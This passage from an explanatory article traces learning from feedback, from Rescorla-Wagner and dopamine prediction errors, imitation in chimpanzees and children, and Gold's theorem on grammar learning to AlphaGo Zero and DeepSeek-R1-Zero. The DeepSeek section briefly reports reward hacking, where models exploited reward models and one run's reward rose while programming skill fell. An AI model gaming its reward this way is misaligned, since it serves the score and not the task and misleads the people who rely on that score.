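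The rule gives this result. After the three trials above, the light predicts 0.875, so the error on the first trial with both cues is 0.125. The light and the sound each gain 0.0625, which brings the total prediction to 1, and the sound then stays at 0.0625 however many more times food follows it. In a rat that starts with both cues, each cue gains 0.5 on the first trial, and the sound stays at 0.5. If learning depended only on how often the sound came before food, two rats given the same number of these pairings should learn the same amount about the sound.

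Schultz and colleagues refer to rival theories that explain effects like blocking through changes in attention, so blocking does not prove that the rule is correct. A rat might learn little about the sound because it has stopped paying attention to a cue that adds nothing new.

### Dopamine

Schultz and his co-authors linked prediction error to the activity of neurons that release dopamine. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, their firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice would have arrived.

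The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event, so it can't account for this timing. Schultz and colleagues used the temporal difference method, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced into psychology in the early 1980s. It calculates an error at every moment t:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Here r is the reward at that moment, V is the reward the animal predicts from then on, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and the juice is worth 1, an unexpected light raises a trained monkey's prediction from 0 to 1, so δ is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice is due, δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 if it arrives and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 if it doesn't. These values match the burst at the light, the lack of response to the juice, and the drop in firing when the juice fails to arrive.

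A learner like this doesn't need a judge to compare its prediction with the outcome, but something must still determine what counts as a reward. Schultz and colleagues note that a reward's value depends on the animal's internal state and past experience. They add that a single error number doesn't identify the kind of reward, so an animal guided only by that number might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

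Later experiments have both strengthened and complicated the theory. In *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, Steinberg and colleagues (2013) stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking procedure, when the rats received the reward they expected. The rats then learned about a cue that blocking would normally have kept them from learning about. This is better evidence than recordings alone because it shows that dopamine activity can cause learning. But Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009) found that unpleasant events excite some dopamine neurons in monkeys, which would not be expected if the neurons all carried one general reward signal. Jeong and colleagues (2022) dispute the temporal difference account itself, arguing that dopamine release in mice fits better with a process that works backward from a reward to its likely cause.

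### Chimpanzees, children and a puzzle box

Sutton told Patel that imitation is not a basic process of animal learning. The basic processes he had in mind were prediction and trial and error. Research on chimpanzees suggests that his claim about imitation is too strong, although chimpanzees copy less than children do.

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. A woman showed each chimpanzee how to get food out of a box with a metal tool. She pushed the tool into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out the food. Each chimpanzee watched this three times before its first attempt and once before each of the next two. It did the task with both an opaque box and a clear one, in which it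 could see the barrier stop the tool.

Six chimpanzees began with the opaque box, and a median of 59% of their tool insertions went into the useless top hole. This fell to 6% when they moved to the clear box. For the six that began with the clear box, the median was 0%, and it rose to 8% when they moved to the opaque one, which was not a statistically significant increase. They had apparently learned from the clear box that the top hole was useless, and used this knowledge when they could no longer see inside.

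The top hole gave no food, so the chimpanzees' frequent use of it in the opaque box is hard to explain unless they were copying. Horner and Whiten also varied how the person opened the door. Chimpanzees that saw her lift it lifted it in a median of 96% of their own openings, against 33% for those that saw her slide it. These groups were small, but both results point towards imitation, which means copying how someone does something. With the clear box, the animals relied more on emulation, which means trying to get the same result in one's own way.

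The 16 children, aged three and four, kept using the top hole even when they could see that it did nothing. Among those who began with the opaque box, median use of the top hole was 71% with that box and 80% with the clear one. Children in a pilot study had said that the game was about copying, so the researchers tried to discourage copying for its own sake. In the main experiment, the adult told the children they could do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a cartoon sticker, and left the room.

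Horner and Whiten think the children may have seen the extra step as something the adult did on purpose, even if they knew it was mechanically useless, so the chimpanzees did not necessarily understand the box better. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, three-year-olds left out an irrelevant action when the adult had said "Oops" after it. Horner and Whiten's children may therefore have been trying to do the task the adult's way, in which case leaving out the extra step would have been a mistake.

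Other work supports a difference of degree between chimpanzees and children. In Call, Carpenter and Tomasello's *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005), chimpanzees mainly reproduced the results of a demonstration, while children often reproduced the actions. But *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee* reports that chimpanzees copied local traditions from one another to a significant extent, and that they failed in "ghost" experiments, in which they could see no demonstrator. This suggests that watching another animal can help a chimpanzee more than seeing only the result.

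Watching someone else's mistakes may help less. *Learning from other's mistakes?* (Horner and Whiten, 2007) compared learners who saw only successful attempts at a task, which used a tube with a trap in it, with learners who also saw errors. Neither chimpanzees nor children benefited from seeing the errors, though the task was difficult for everyone. An observer has to work out what caused someone else's failure before she knows what to do differently.

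### When feedback makes people do worse

Even accurate feedback can make performance worse. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 measured effects from experiments with a total of 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, a moderate benefit, but in more than a third of cases it made performance worse. Sampling error could not explain this, and they found no evidence that news of failure and news of success had different average effects.

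Their explanation is that feedback changes what people pay attention to. It helps when it directs attention to the task and how to do it, and helps less as attention moves towards the person's view of herself. Someone who hears that her line was half an inch too long can draw a shorter one, but if she hears that she did worse than everyone else in the room, she may spend the next attempt worrying about how she looks to them. The theory was preliminary, but it would explain why feedback about success and feedback about failure did not differ in their average effect, since praise can also turn a person's attention to herself.

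A reward in GRPO changes a language model's parameters by a fixed calculation, but a person has to interpret a teacher's mark before she can use it. She may conclude that it is about her ability, or about what the teacher thinks of her.

### Knowing the maze and running it

Almost all these experiments measured what learners did and treated it as evidence of what they had learned. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik showed in 1930 that the two can differ widely. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* describes how they put three groups of hungry rats through a maze, one run per rat each day. One group found food at the end of the maze from the first day, one never found any, and one found food only from day 11.

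The rats with regular food made steadily fewer errors. The two groups without food improved only a little over the first ten days. On day 12, after a single run with food, the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. One meal could hardly have taught them the whole route, so they must have learned much of it while exploring without food. Tolman called this latent learning.

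A prediction-error rule that applies only to food can't explain this. For ten days these rats expected no food and got none, so λ and ΣV were both 0 and the rule would have produced no learning. But the rats could still have been learning from errors about other things. A rat that expects an open passage and runs into a dead end can correct its prediction about the maze. Being taken out of the maze at the end may also have been a small reward, which would explain the slight improvement before day 11, though not the sudden one after it.

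Feedback can also change behaviour without improving knowledge. *Effects of biased feedback on learning and deciding* (Herzog and Fahle, 1999) found that biased feedback in the vernier task led people to change their criterion for choosing an answer. *Reverse feedback induces position and orientation specific changes* (Herzog, Ewald and colleagues) likewise describes the strong effect of reversing some of the feedback as a bias in people's decisions rather than a change in what they perceived. Such a bias alone can cause a large drop in accuracy. Suppose someone correctly identifies 84% of both left and right displacements. If she becomes more inclined to answer "left", she might identify 98% of the left ones but only 50% of the right ones. Her overall accuracy would fall from 84% to 74%, although by the standard measure of sensitivity she could tell the two apart as well as before.

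Learning something is therefore separate from showing it, and a change in performance after feedback may reflect either. Timing can help distinguish them. If performance jumps before the feedback could have supplied the necessary information, the learner probably had most of it already. Tolman and Honzik could see this only because they changed the reward halfway through. The rats that never found food had explored the same maze for longer than the third group had before its first meal, and they probably knew the route too, but they were still making many errors at the end of the experiment.

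## Children's grammar: learning from correct examples alone

A child learning her first language hears many sentences, but people seldom tell her which strings of words are ungrammatical. Researchers call the sentences she hears positive evidence, and information that a string is ungrammatical negative evidence. The blindfolded line-drawers who heard nothing about their errors did not improve, yet children with little negative evidence learn to reject ungrammatical strings that nobody has warned them about. Unlike the line-drawers, children hear correct examples. Mathematicians have worked out what a learner can achieve from such examples, and the answer depends on whether she has to identify the language, speak it, or spot mistakes in it.

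### What parents correct

According to Seedhouse, the claim that parents do not correct grammar goes back to Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon's *Derivational Complexity and Order of Acquisition in Child Speech* (1970). Brown and Hanlon did not find "even a shred of evidence" that parents' approval or disapproval depended on grammar. Parents reacted to whether what the child said was true. In Brown's recordings, a girl called Eve said "He a girl" about her mother, who answered "That's right". Another girl said "There's the animal farmhouse", which is grammatical, but her mother disagreed because the building was a lighthouse. A child who took these reactions as feedback on grammar would have concluded that the first sentence was grammatical and the second was not.

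In *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, Chouinard and Clark (2003) looked for a less direct kind of correction in recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults often restated what they thought the child had meant. If a child says "I falled", for instance, her father may ask "You fell?" Adults reformulated sentences with errors significantly more often than they repeated sentences without them, and they did so at similar rates for mistakes of pronunciation, word form, vocabulary and syntax. The children showed that they noticed by repeating the corrected words, acknowledging them with "yeah" or "uh-huh", and objecting when the adult had misunderstood.

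A reformulation provides more information than simply marking a sentence wrong, because it supplies the correct version as well as a hint that there was a mistake. The hint is noisy, since adults also rephrase sentences that were fine. Suppose they rephrase 40% of ungrammatical sentences and 20% of grammatical ones. A rephrasing then only doubles the odds that the child made a mistake. Chouinard and Clark think children can do better than this, because a child who sees that the adult means the same thing in different words can infer that the adult is correcting the mistake. They have good evidence that such corrections exist and that children attend to them. It is much harder to tell whether children need them, since all five children in the study received them.

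The dispute matters because a child who is never corrected could make mistakes that correct examples don't expose. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, imagines a child who accepts every English sentence but also accepts "Kicked Mary the boy". Everything she hears fits her grammar, so no further example can expose the error. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* discusses the textbook case, in which a child hears "The boy will win" and "Will the boy win?" and might conclude that a question moves the auxiliary verb to the front. If she moved the first auxiliary in "The boy who can swim will win", she would get "Can the boy who swim will win?" Many linguists have argued that children must be born with knowledge that rules out such grammars, and researchers have often treated a theorem by Mark Gold as the precise form of this argument.

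### Gold's theorem

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), Gold treated a language as a set of strings over a finite alphabet and considered two ways of presenting it to a learner. A text is an infinite sequence of strings from the language, in any order and with any repetitions, in which every string of the language appears at least once. An informant presents every possible string over the alphabet and labels each one as in or out of the language.

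A learner is any rule that takes the examples so far and guesses a language. It identifies a language in the limit from texts if, on every text for that language, its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. The learner does not have to know that this has happened. It identifies a class of languages if it identifies every language in the class. Gold proved that no learner can identify from texts a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language.

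An alphabet with a single letter is enough to see why. Let L₁ be {a}, L₂ be {a, aa}, L₃ be {a, aa, aaa}, and so on, and let L∞ be the set of all strings of a's. Suppose that some learner could identify all of these. An opponent could then choose the examples like this:

1. Repeat "a". A text for L₁ contains nothing else, so the learner must at some point guess L₁.
2. Switch to "aa" and repeat it. The whole sequence is now a text for L₂, so the learner must at some point guess L₂.
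3. Switch to "aaa" until the learner guesses L₃, then to "aaaa", and carry on in the same way.

Every string of a's eventually appears, so the complete sequence is a text for L∞. But the learner keeps guessing L₁, L₂, L₃, … and never settles on L∞. If it does not switch at some stage, the opponent can stay at that stage, and the learner fails on that finite language instead. The argument works for any infinite language, because one can list its strings as s₁, s₂, s₃, … and use the finite languages {s₁}, {s₁, s₂}, … in place of L₁, L₂, and so on.

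A learner could always guess the smallest language that fits the examples, so after hearing nothing longer than "aaa" it would guess L₃. This learner would identify every finite language but fail on L∞. A learner that always guesses L∞ would fail on all the others. Gold's theorem shows that no learner can identify all of these languages.

An informant removes the difficulty. The learner can guess L∞ until it meets a string labelled "out", and from then on guess the language whose longest string is one letter shorter than the shortest rejected string. If the language is L₃, the label "out" on "aaaa" will eventually appear, whereas correct examples alone can never rule out longer strings. An informant also makes any list of languages learnable, provided the learner can check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list. The learner can guess the first language that agrees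 with all the labels so far, because every wrong language before the right one disagrees with some label that will eventually appear.

Johnson corrects several common misreadings of the theorem. It concerns classes of languages, and a learner can trivially learn any single language by always guessing it. The complexity of a language's grammar is irrelevant, as the strings of a's show. The theorem also covers every possible learner, including those with biases and poor memories, so a general preference for simple rules does not make the same class of languages learnable. The theorem does not establish that children are born with knowledge specific to language. The languages that people can speak may not form a class of Gold's kind, perhaps because of general limits on what people can remember and process. Children may also have an easier task than Gold's learners.

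### Ways around the theorem

Removing L∞ makes the class learnable, since the cautious learner identifies every language that remains. In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can identify a class from texts exactly when each language in it has a finite set of tell-tale strings, such that no other language in the class contains them all and lies entirely inside that language. Once the learner has heard these strings, it can guess the language without the risk that the true one is a smaller language inside it. L∞ has no such set, because any finite collection of strings of a's also fits inside some Lₙ. Johnson points out that even an infinite class is trivially learnable if no two of its languages share a sentence.

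Gold's proof also relies on an opponent who repeats "a" until the learner is fooled, and parents do not choose their sentences this way. James Horning showed in 1969 that if the examples are drawn at random from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a learner can identify that grammar with probability approaching 1. The learner weighs how plausible each candidate grammar was beforehand and how well it predicts the examples. In 2007 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi obtained a related result for language from any computable random source. Their ideal learner favours candidates that a short computer program can describe, and its prediction errors shrink towards zero. No real computer could run this learner, because no algorithm can always find the shortest program.

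The strings of a's show why probabilities help. Suppose speakers of L∞ say "a" half of the time, "aa" a quarter of the time, "aaa" an eighth of the time, and so on. Suppose speakers of L₃ use their three strings in the same proportions to one another, 4 : 2 : 1. A speaker of L∞ would say something longer than "aaa" one time in eight, so every example without a longer string favours L₃ a little:

probability of n short examples under L₃ ÷ probability under L∞ = (8/7)ⁿ

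This ratio is about 4 after 10 examples and nearly 800 after 50. Nobody has told the learner that "aaaa" is wrong, but a speaker of the larger language would probably have said it by now. Researchers call this absence indirect negative evidence. Next-token prediction has something similar built in, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising the probability of the token that appears in the text lowers the total for the rest.

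Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, distinguish strong sampling, in which the learner assumes the examples are drawn from the distribution of grammatical sentences, from weak sampling, in which she assumes nothing about how they were chosen. A construction's absence from the examples counts as evidence against it only under strong sampling. In their experiments with artificial languages, adults could learn in either way, depending on how the task was presented.

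Random examples alone are not enough. The ratio of 800 depends on knowing that speakers of L∞ use longer strings one time in eight. If they might use them only one time in a billion, 50 examples without "aaaa" would be very weak evidence against L∞. A child must also decide which absences count, since she never hears most grammatical sentences. She has probably never heard "The otter mislaid a trombone", but she should accept it. A missing pattern is better evidence than a missing sentence. If she often hears "give the library a book" and the verb "donate", but never "donate the library a book", she has some reason to think that people don't say it.

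### Speaking without identifying the language

A child has to talk but does not have to name a grammar. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) therefore keeps Gold's opponent but has the learner produce a string of its own after each example. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the target language and has not yet appeared among the examples. As in Gold's texts, nobody tells it whether its strings are right.

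The theorem assumes a possibly infinite list of candidate languages that includes the target. The learner can check whether any string belongs to any candidate but does not know which candidate is the target. Every language on the list must be infinite, because a learner would eventually run out of new strings in a finite one. Under these assumptions, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm succeeds for every such list, including lists from which no learner could identify the target.

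The requirement that languages be infinite excludes L₁, L₂ and L₃, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan show the same problem with infinite sequences of evenly spaced integers. Some have a first number and continue upwards, and others run forever in both directions. An opponent can present 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "every integer from 0 up", then add −1 and continue until it guesses "every integer from −1 up", and repeat this forever. The learner therefore cannot identify the language. But once it has heard 4 and 7, it can safely say 10, 13 and 16, because every sequence in the class that contains 4 and 7 also contains those numbers.

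Some lists offer no such safe continuation. A learner that produces strings from the first candidate that fits the examples may make mistakes forever, because no example can rule out a candidate that contains the whole target plus other strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's solution uses what they call critical languages, which are candidates that fit all the examples so far and lie inside every earlier candidate on the list that also fits them. At step t, the learner looks at the first t candidates and produces an unseen string from the last critical one.

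Suppose the list runs: all positive whole numbers, multiples of 3, even numbers, multiples of 4. The target is the even numbers. If the learner always says the lowest number it has not yet heard from the last critical language, it behaves like this:

| Examples so far | Critical languages | Learner says | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 24, 36, 48 | All numbers; multiples of 3 | 3 | No |
| The same, then 8 | All numbers; even numbers; multiples of 4 | 4 | Yes |
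| The same, then 10 | All numbers; even numbers | 2 | Yes |

The method succeeds because the learner can say something correct while working from the wrong language, as in the second row. Any candidate listed before the target that lacks part of it eventually conflicts with an example and drops out. The remaining earlier candidates all contain the target, so the target is critical from then on. Any critical language further down the list lies inside the target, so it is safe to speak from, even if the learner never finds out which language is the target.

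In exchange, the learner gives up breadth. In the second row, it produces only multiples of 4, and on other lists its range may keep shrinking. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. Their definition permits this, and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) makes explicit that the learner is allowed to leave some strings of the language unsaid forever. A child who kept to an ever narrower set of safe sentences would pass this test, though nobody would say that she had learned English. Later work, including *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) by Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, has found that requiring breadth makes the task harder, and under some definitions as hard as identification.

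### Spotting mistakes

A learner that can produce correct statements may still be unable to recognise incorrect ones. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) apply Gold's set-up to hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. The target language is the set of all true statements, and each candidate language is one way the world might be. A detector receives true statements one at a time and can ask whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle, correctly, on whether the model produces anything false. They prove that a detector can do this for a list of candidates exactly when a learner could identify every language on the list from texts.

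The strings of a's, which this theorem does cover, show the difficulty. Suppose the model can produce all of them. If an opponent presents only "a", the detector must eventually report a hallucination, because the truth may be L₁, which excludes "aa". The opponent then adds "aa" and waits for the detector to report a hallucination again, which it must do because the truth may now be L₂. If this continues forever, the examples form a text for L∞, which contains every string the model can produce, but the detector keeps reporting hallucinations.

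Karbasi and colleagues prove the general case by turning a detector into a learner. The learner takes each candidate that fits the examples and runs the detector as if a model produced exactly that candidate's strings. It then guesses the first candidate that the detector clears. Candidates that lack a true statement drop out when that statement appears, and the detector eventually rejects those that contain a false one. (One of their illustrations is mistaken. They present the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on as a class with no detector, but a learner can identify the right language by taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers it hears. The theorem does not depend on this example.)

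Detection becomes possible when the detector also receives labelled errors. If it receives every possible statement, correctly labelled true or false, it can report a hallucination as soon as it finds a statement labelled false that the model would produce. Any such statement will turn up eventually, so this works for every list of candidates. The proof is short because the assumption is generous enough that the detector never has to generalise from one falsehood to another. After any finite number of labels, a hallucination it has found is conclusive, but finding none may only mean that the relevant falsehood has not come up yet.

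Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for RLHF and for the importance of expert labels. That is a stretch, because raters in RLHF usually say which answer they prefer rather than label statements true or false, and they see only a tiny share of what a model could say. The proof also doesn't require the labels to come from people, so a program that gave correct labels would work just as well.

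The set-up also assumes that every statement is either true or false, that the true examples contain no errors, and that the detector has unlimited computing power. Karbasi and colleagues reasonably argue that these simplifications make the impossibility result more worrying, since real detectors work in worse conditions. But the detector in the theorem learns only whether the model can produce a statement, while real detectors may also have information about how often it does. SelfCheckGPT, a method that Karbasi and colleagues discuss, asks a model the same question several times, on the idea that true answers tend to recur while invented ones vary.

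### What finite data can settle

Negative examples are therefore necessary for some tasks and not for others:

| Task | From correct examples alone | With every string correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the language (Gold, Angluin) | Only for classes with tell-tale strings | Possible for any list |
| Produce new valid strings (Kleinberg and Mullainathan) | Possible for any list of infinite languages | Possible, but the labels are unnecessary |
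| Detect whether a model errs (Karbasi and colleagues) | Only where identification is possible | Possible for any list |

Known probabilities can change the first column, as Horning's result did for identification. All the entries describe what happens eventually, but a child has only a few years. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this limitation with two candidate languages, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. A learner can identify the right one in the limit by guessing "even length" until it hears a string of odd length. But no fixed number of examples is enough to identify the language, because the first odd-length string may always come next. For producing strings, they prove that with any finite list of candidate languages, a learner can avoid errors after a fixed number of distinct examples. In this case it needs no examples, since strings of even length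 are valid in both languages.

Impossibility in the limit may matter just as little in practice. The learner that heard 50 short strings of a's had good reason to guess L₃, even though no learner can identify that whole class from every text. *One model for the learning of language* describes a program that learns rules for generating strings from relatively little positive data while searching a broad class of possible computations. This is evidence against the view that a learner must start with tight, language-specific constraints, although children may learn differently. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's procedure depends on every example the learner has heard, a requirement that *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) relaxes.

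Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a learner needs in practice and how many of them can be wrong. Which examples the learner gets probably matters a great deal. A random list of false statements may have to be very long before it includes the mistakes that a particular model makes. A father who answers "I falled" with "You fell?" responds to a mistake his daughter has just made, so a few such corrections could help her more than a long list of errors she would never have made.

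## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: checked answers in place of human solutions

A learner can discover its mistakes in a game without a person to correct it, because bad moves tend to lose. Google DeepMind relied on this in 2017 to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any human games. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied a similar idea to a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model improved at competition mathematics through reinforcement learning on checked answers, with no worked solutions to copy at that stage. But an answer key is a weaker check than the rules of Go, and R1-Zero started with much more help from people than AlphaGo Zero did.

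### AlphaGo Zero and the rules of Go

The original AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, then improved by playing against itself. One version, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), did not train on human moves and started with a neural network whose parameters were random. Given a board position, the network produced a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

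Before each move, the program used the network to look ahead with 1,600 simulations. This search produced new move probabilities, π, which were usually better than the network's own. The program played the game to the end, recorded the result z as +1 or −1, and adjusted the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(move) · log p(move)

(The full formula adds a small penalty for large parameters.) If the network estimated 0.6 and the player then lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. The second term has the same form as a language model's pretraining loss, but the moves to imitate come from the program's own search rather than from a person.

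After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The two programs also differed in design, so this match doesn't show how much training on human games mattered. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict moves from human games. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day and reached a higher level of play.

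The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won. The researchers used a version called Tromp–Taylor scoring so that a program could score any final position, because the usual rules are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. Winning is the whole aim of the game, so the score is not a proxy for something else. Self-play also supplies opponents of the right strength, since a player that faces itself wins about half the time. In mathematics, by contrast, each problem needs its own answer key, and a correct final answer is only indirect evidence of sound reasoning.

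### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A short template told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the kinds of problems in the company's reinforcement learning data: mathematics from regional contests to international olympiads, programming tasks, bugs from real software projects, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. (The list covers between 80,000 and 90,000 problems, but the training schedule implies about 208,000 for R1-Zero, so its actual set may have been different.)

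An answer earned an accuracy reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* also describes. A program compared the final answer with the reference answer for mathematics and ran the tests for code. The model earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning inside the right tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

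DeepSeek had tried richer signals and given them up. It avoided reward models for reasoning because it had seen language models learn to exploit them in long training runs. Grading the individual steps of a solution ran into the same problem, and it was also hard to define a step or to tell whether an intermediate one was correct. DeepSeek also tried a search like AlphaGo's, but there are vastly more ways to continue a text than a game, and the search requires something like v, an estimate of how well an unfinished attempt is going. This is hard to estimate for a long solution because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

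The remaining method was GRPO. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. Over 10,400 steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. This training took 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, excluding pretraining.

### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

During training, the average response grew to thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek attributes the longer responses to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

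The reward favoured longer reasoning where it led to correct answers, but the researchers also allowed longer attempts. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that length and accuracy both jumped as a result. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and much more frequent after step 8,000.

DeepSeek's best-known example, the "aha moment," is less impressive than its label suggests. While solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." In the published extract, the model then squares both sides of the equation, which is how it had begun the solution.

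*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base produced such moments before any reinforcement learning. It also gives a more mundane reason why answers can grow longer. Some versions of GRPO divide each attempt's update by the attempt's length, so longer wrong answers receive a smaller penalty per token. For example, a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 is penalized 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but 0.00058 if it has 1,000. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not include this division, so this explanation may not apply to R1-Zero.

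### The scores

The standard measure of R1-Zero's progress is the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students with 30 problems across two exams. The model's average single-attempt score started at 15.6%. The January 2025 preprint reported a final score of 71.0%, while the version published in Nature that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports 77.9%. The preprint's training curve ended at around 8,000 steps, so the higher figure probably reflects the final stretch of training with the longer limit. Both versions report 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems, when the model's most common answer among several attempts is scored.

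AIME 2024 is an imperfect test because the exam took place before the base model's training data ended in July 2024. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, but acknowledges that its filter could not catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad is better evidence because it took place after that date. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model the company built from the same base with ordinary methods.

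The gains were largest on hard problems. On a standard set of competition problems, accuracy at the hardest of five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while the three easiest levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. This pattern is expected from GRPO, because its updates are largest when about half the attempts succeed.

### What people still supplied

DeepSeek claims that reinforcement learning removed the need for people to write out reasoning for the model to copy. This is true of R1-Zero, but people contributed in other ways, and in more ways still when DeepSeek turned the experiment into its public model, R1.

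| What people supplied | Used for | Could checked answers have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | R1-Zero and R1 | No, because a check can only select among attempts |
| Problems | R1-Zero and R1 | Partly, since programs can generate puzzles and drop ones that are too easy |
| Answer keys and tests | R1-Zero and R1 | Sometimes, where a program can compute the answer or test a candidate directly |
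| Examples of readable reasoning | R1 | Only their correctness, not their style |
| Standards for helpful and safe answers | R1 | Mostly not |

Pretraining is the largest human contribution. DeepSeek says its base model was pretrained on a great deal of worked reasoning, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Not all of that reasoning came from people, since some web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. In early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, the same approach brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. But Qwen2-Math-7B, which also has 7 billion parameters, reached 22.3% after such training, compared with 7.9% for its makers' own instruction-tuned version. Qwen2-Math-7B specialised in mathematics, so a base model's training data probably matters as well as its size. It was also released before OpenAI's first reasoning model,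 so it could not have learned long reasoning from that model's answers.

The need for an answer key also limited what DeepSeek could teach the model. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Proofs written in the formal language Lean avoid this difficulty. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which used Lean, and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But people had translated the problems into Lean, and a proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means the same as the original question.

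Writing tests for programs can be partly automated. When DeepSeek prepared examples for R1, it collected 7,655 contest problems whose original tests were not public. One of its models wrote programs to generate new tests. The researchers then relied on earlier submissions by human programmers to filter the tests, discarding those that correct submissions failed and keeping those that exposed flawed submissions.

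### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To fix this, DeepSeek went back to the base model and used R1-Zero as a source of examples. It took several thousand problems and kept attempts that had the right answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on these examples. The scores below compare R1-Zero with that intermediate model and with the finished R1:

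| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

The mathematics score drops in the middle column, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. But this model had started again from the base, which scored about 15.6% on AIME, and a few thousand good examples were enough to raise that to 59.0%. Finding those examples had required millions of attempts by R1-Zero, but imitating them passed on much of the gain with little computation.

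DeepSeek then ran more reinforcement learning, with an added reward for the share of words in the intended language. A program can compute that share, but the preference for answers in one language came from people, and the reward slightly lowered performance on code. DeepSeek next collected about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning attempts with correct answers and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. It fine-tuned the base model on these and ran a final round of reinforcement learning that included reward models for helpfulness and safety.

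DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3 instead of human raters. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it had found that using them for longer led to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests.

R1 is therefore better than R1-Zero mostly at following instructions and answering general requests, where no answer key exists. R1-Zero still did better on the Chinese olympiad and on a set of graduate-level science questions.

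### Did the reward teach anything new?

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who called the model "quite influential". One of the disputes that followed is about whether training on checked answers gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. Researchers often approach it with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

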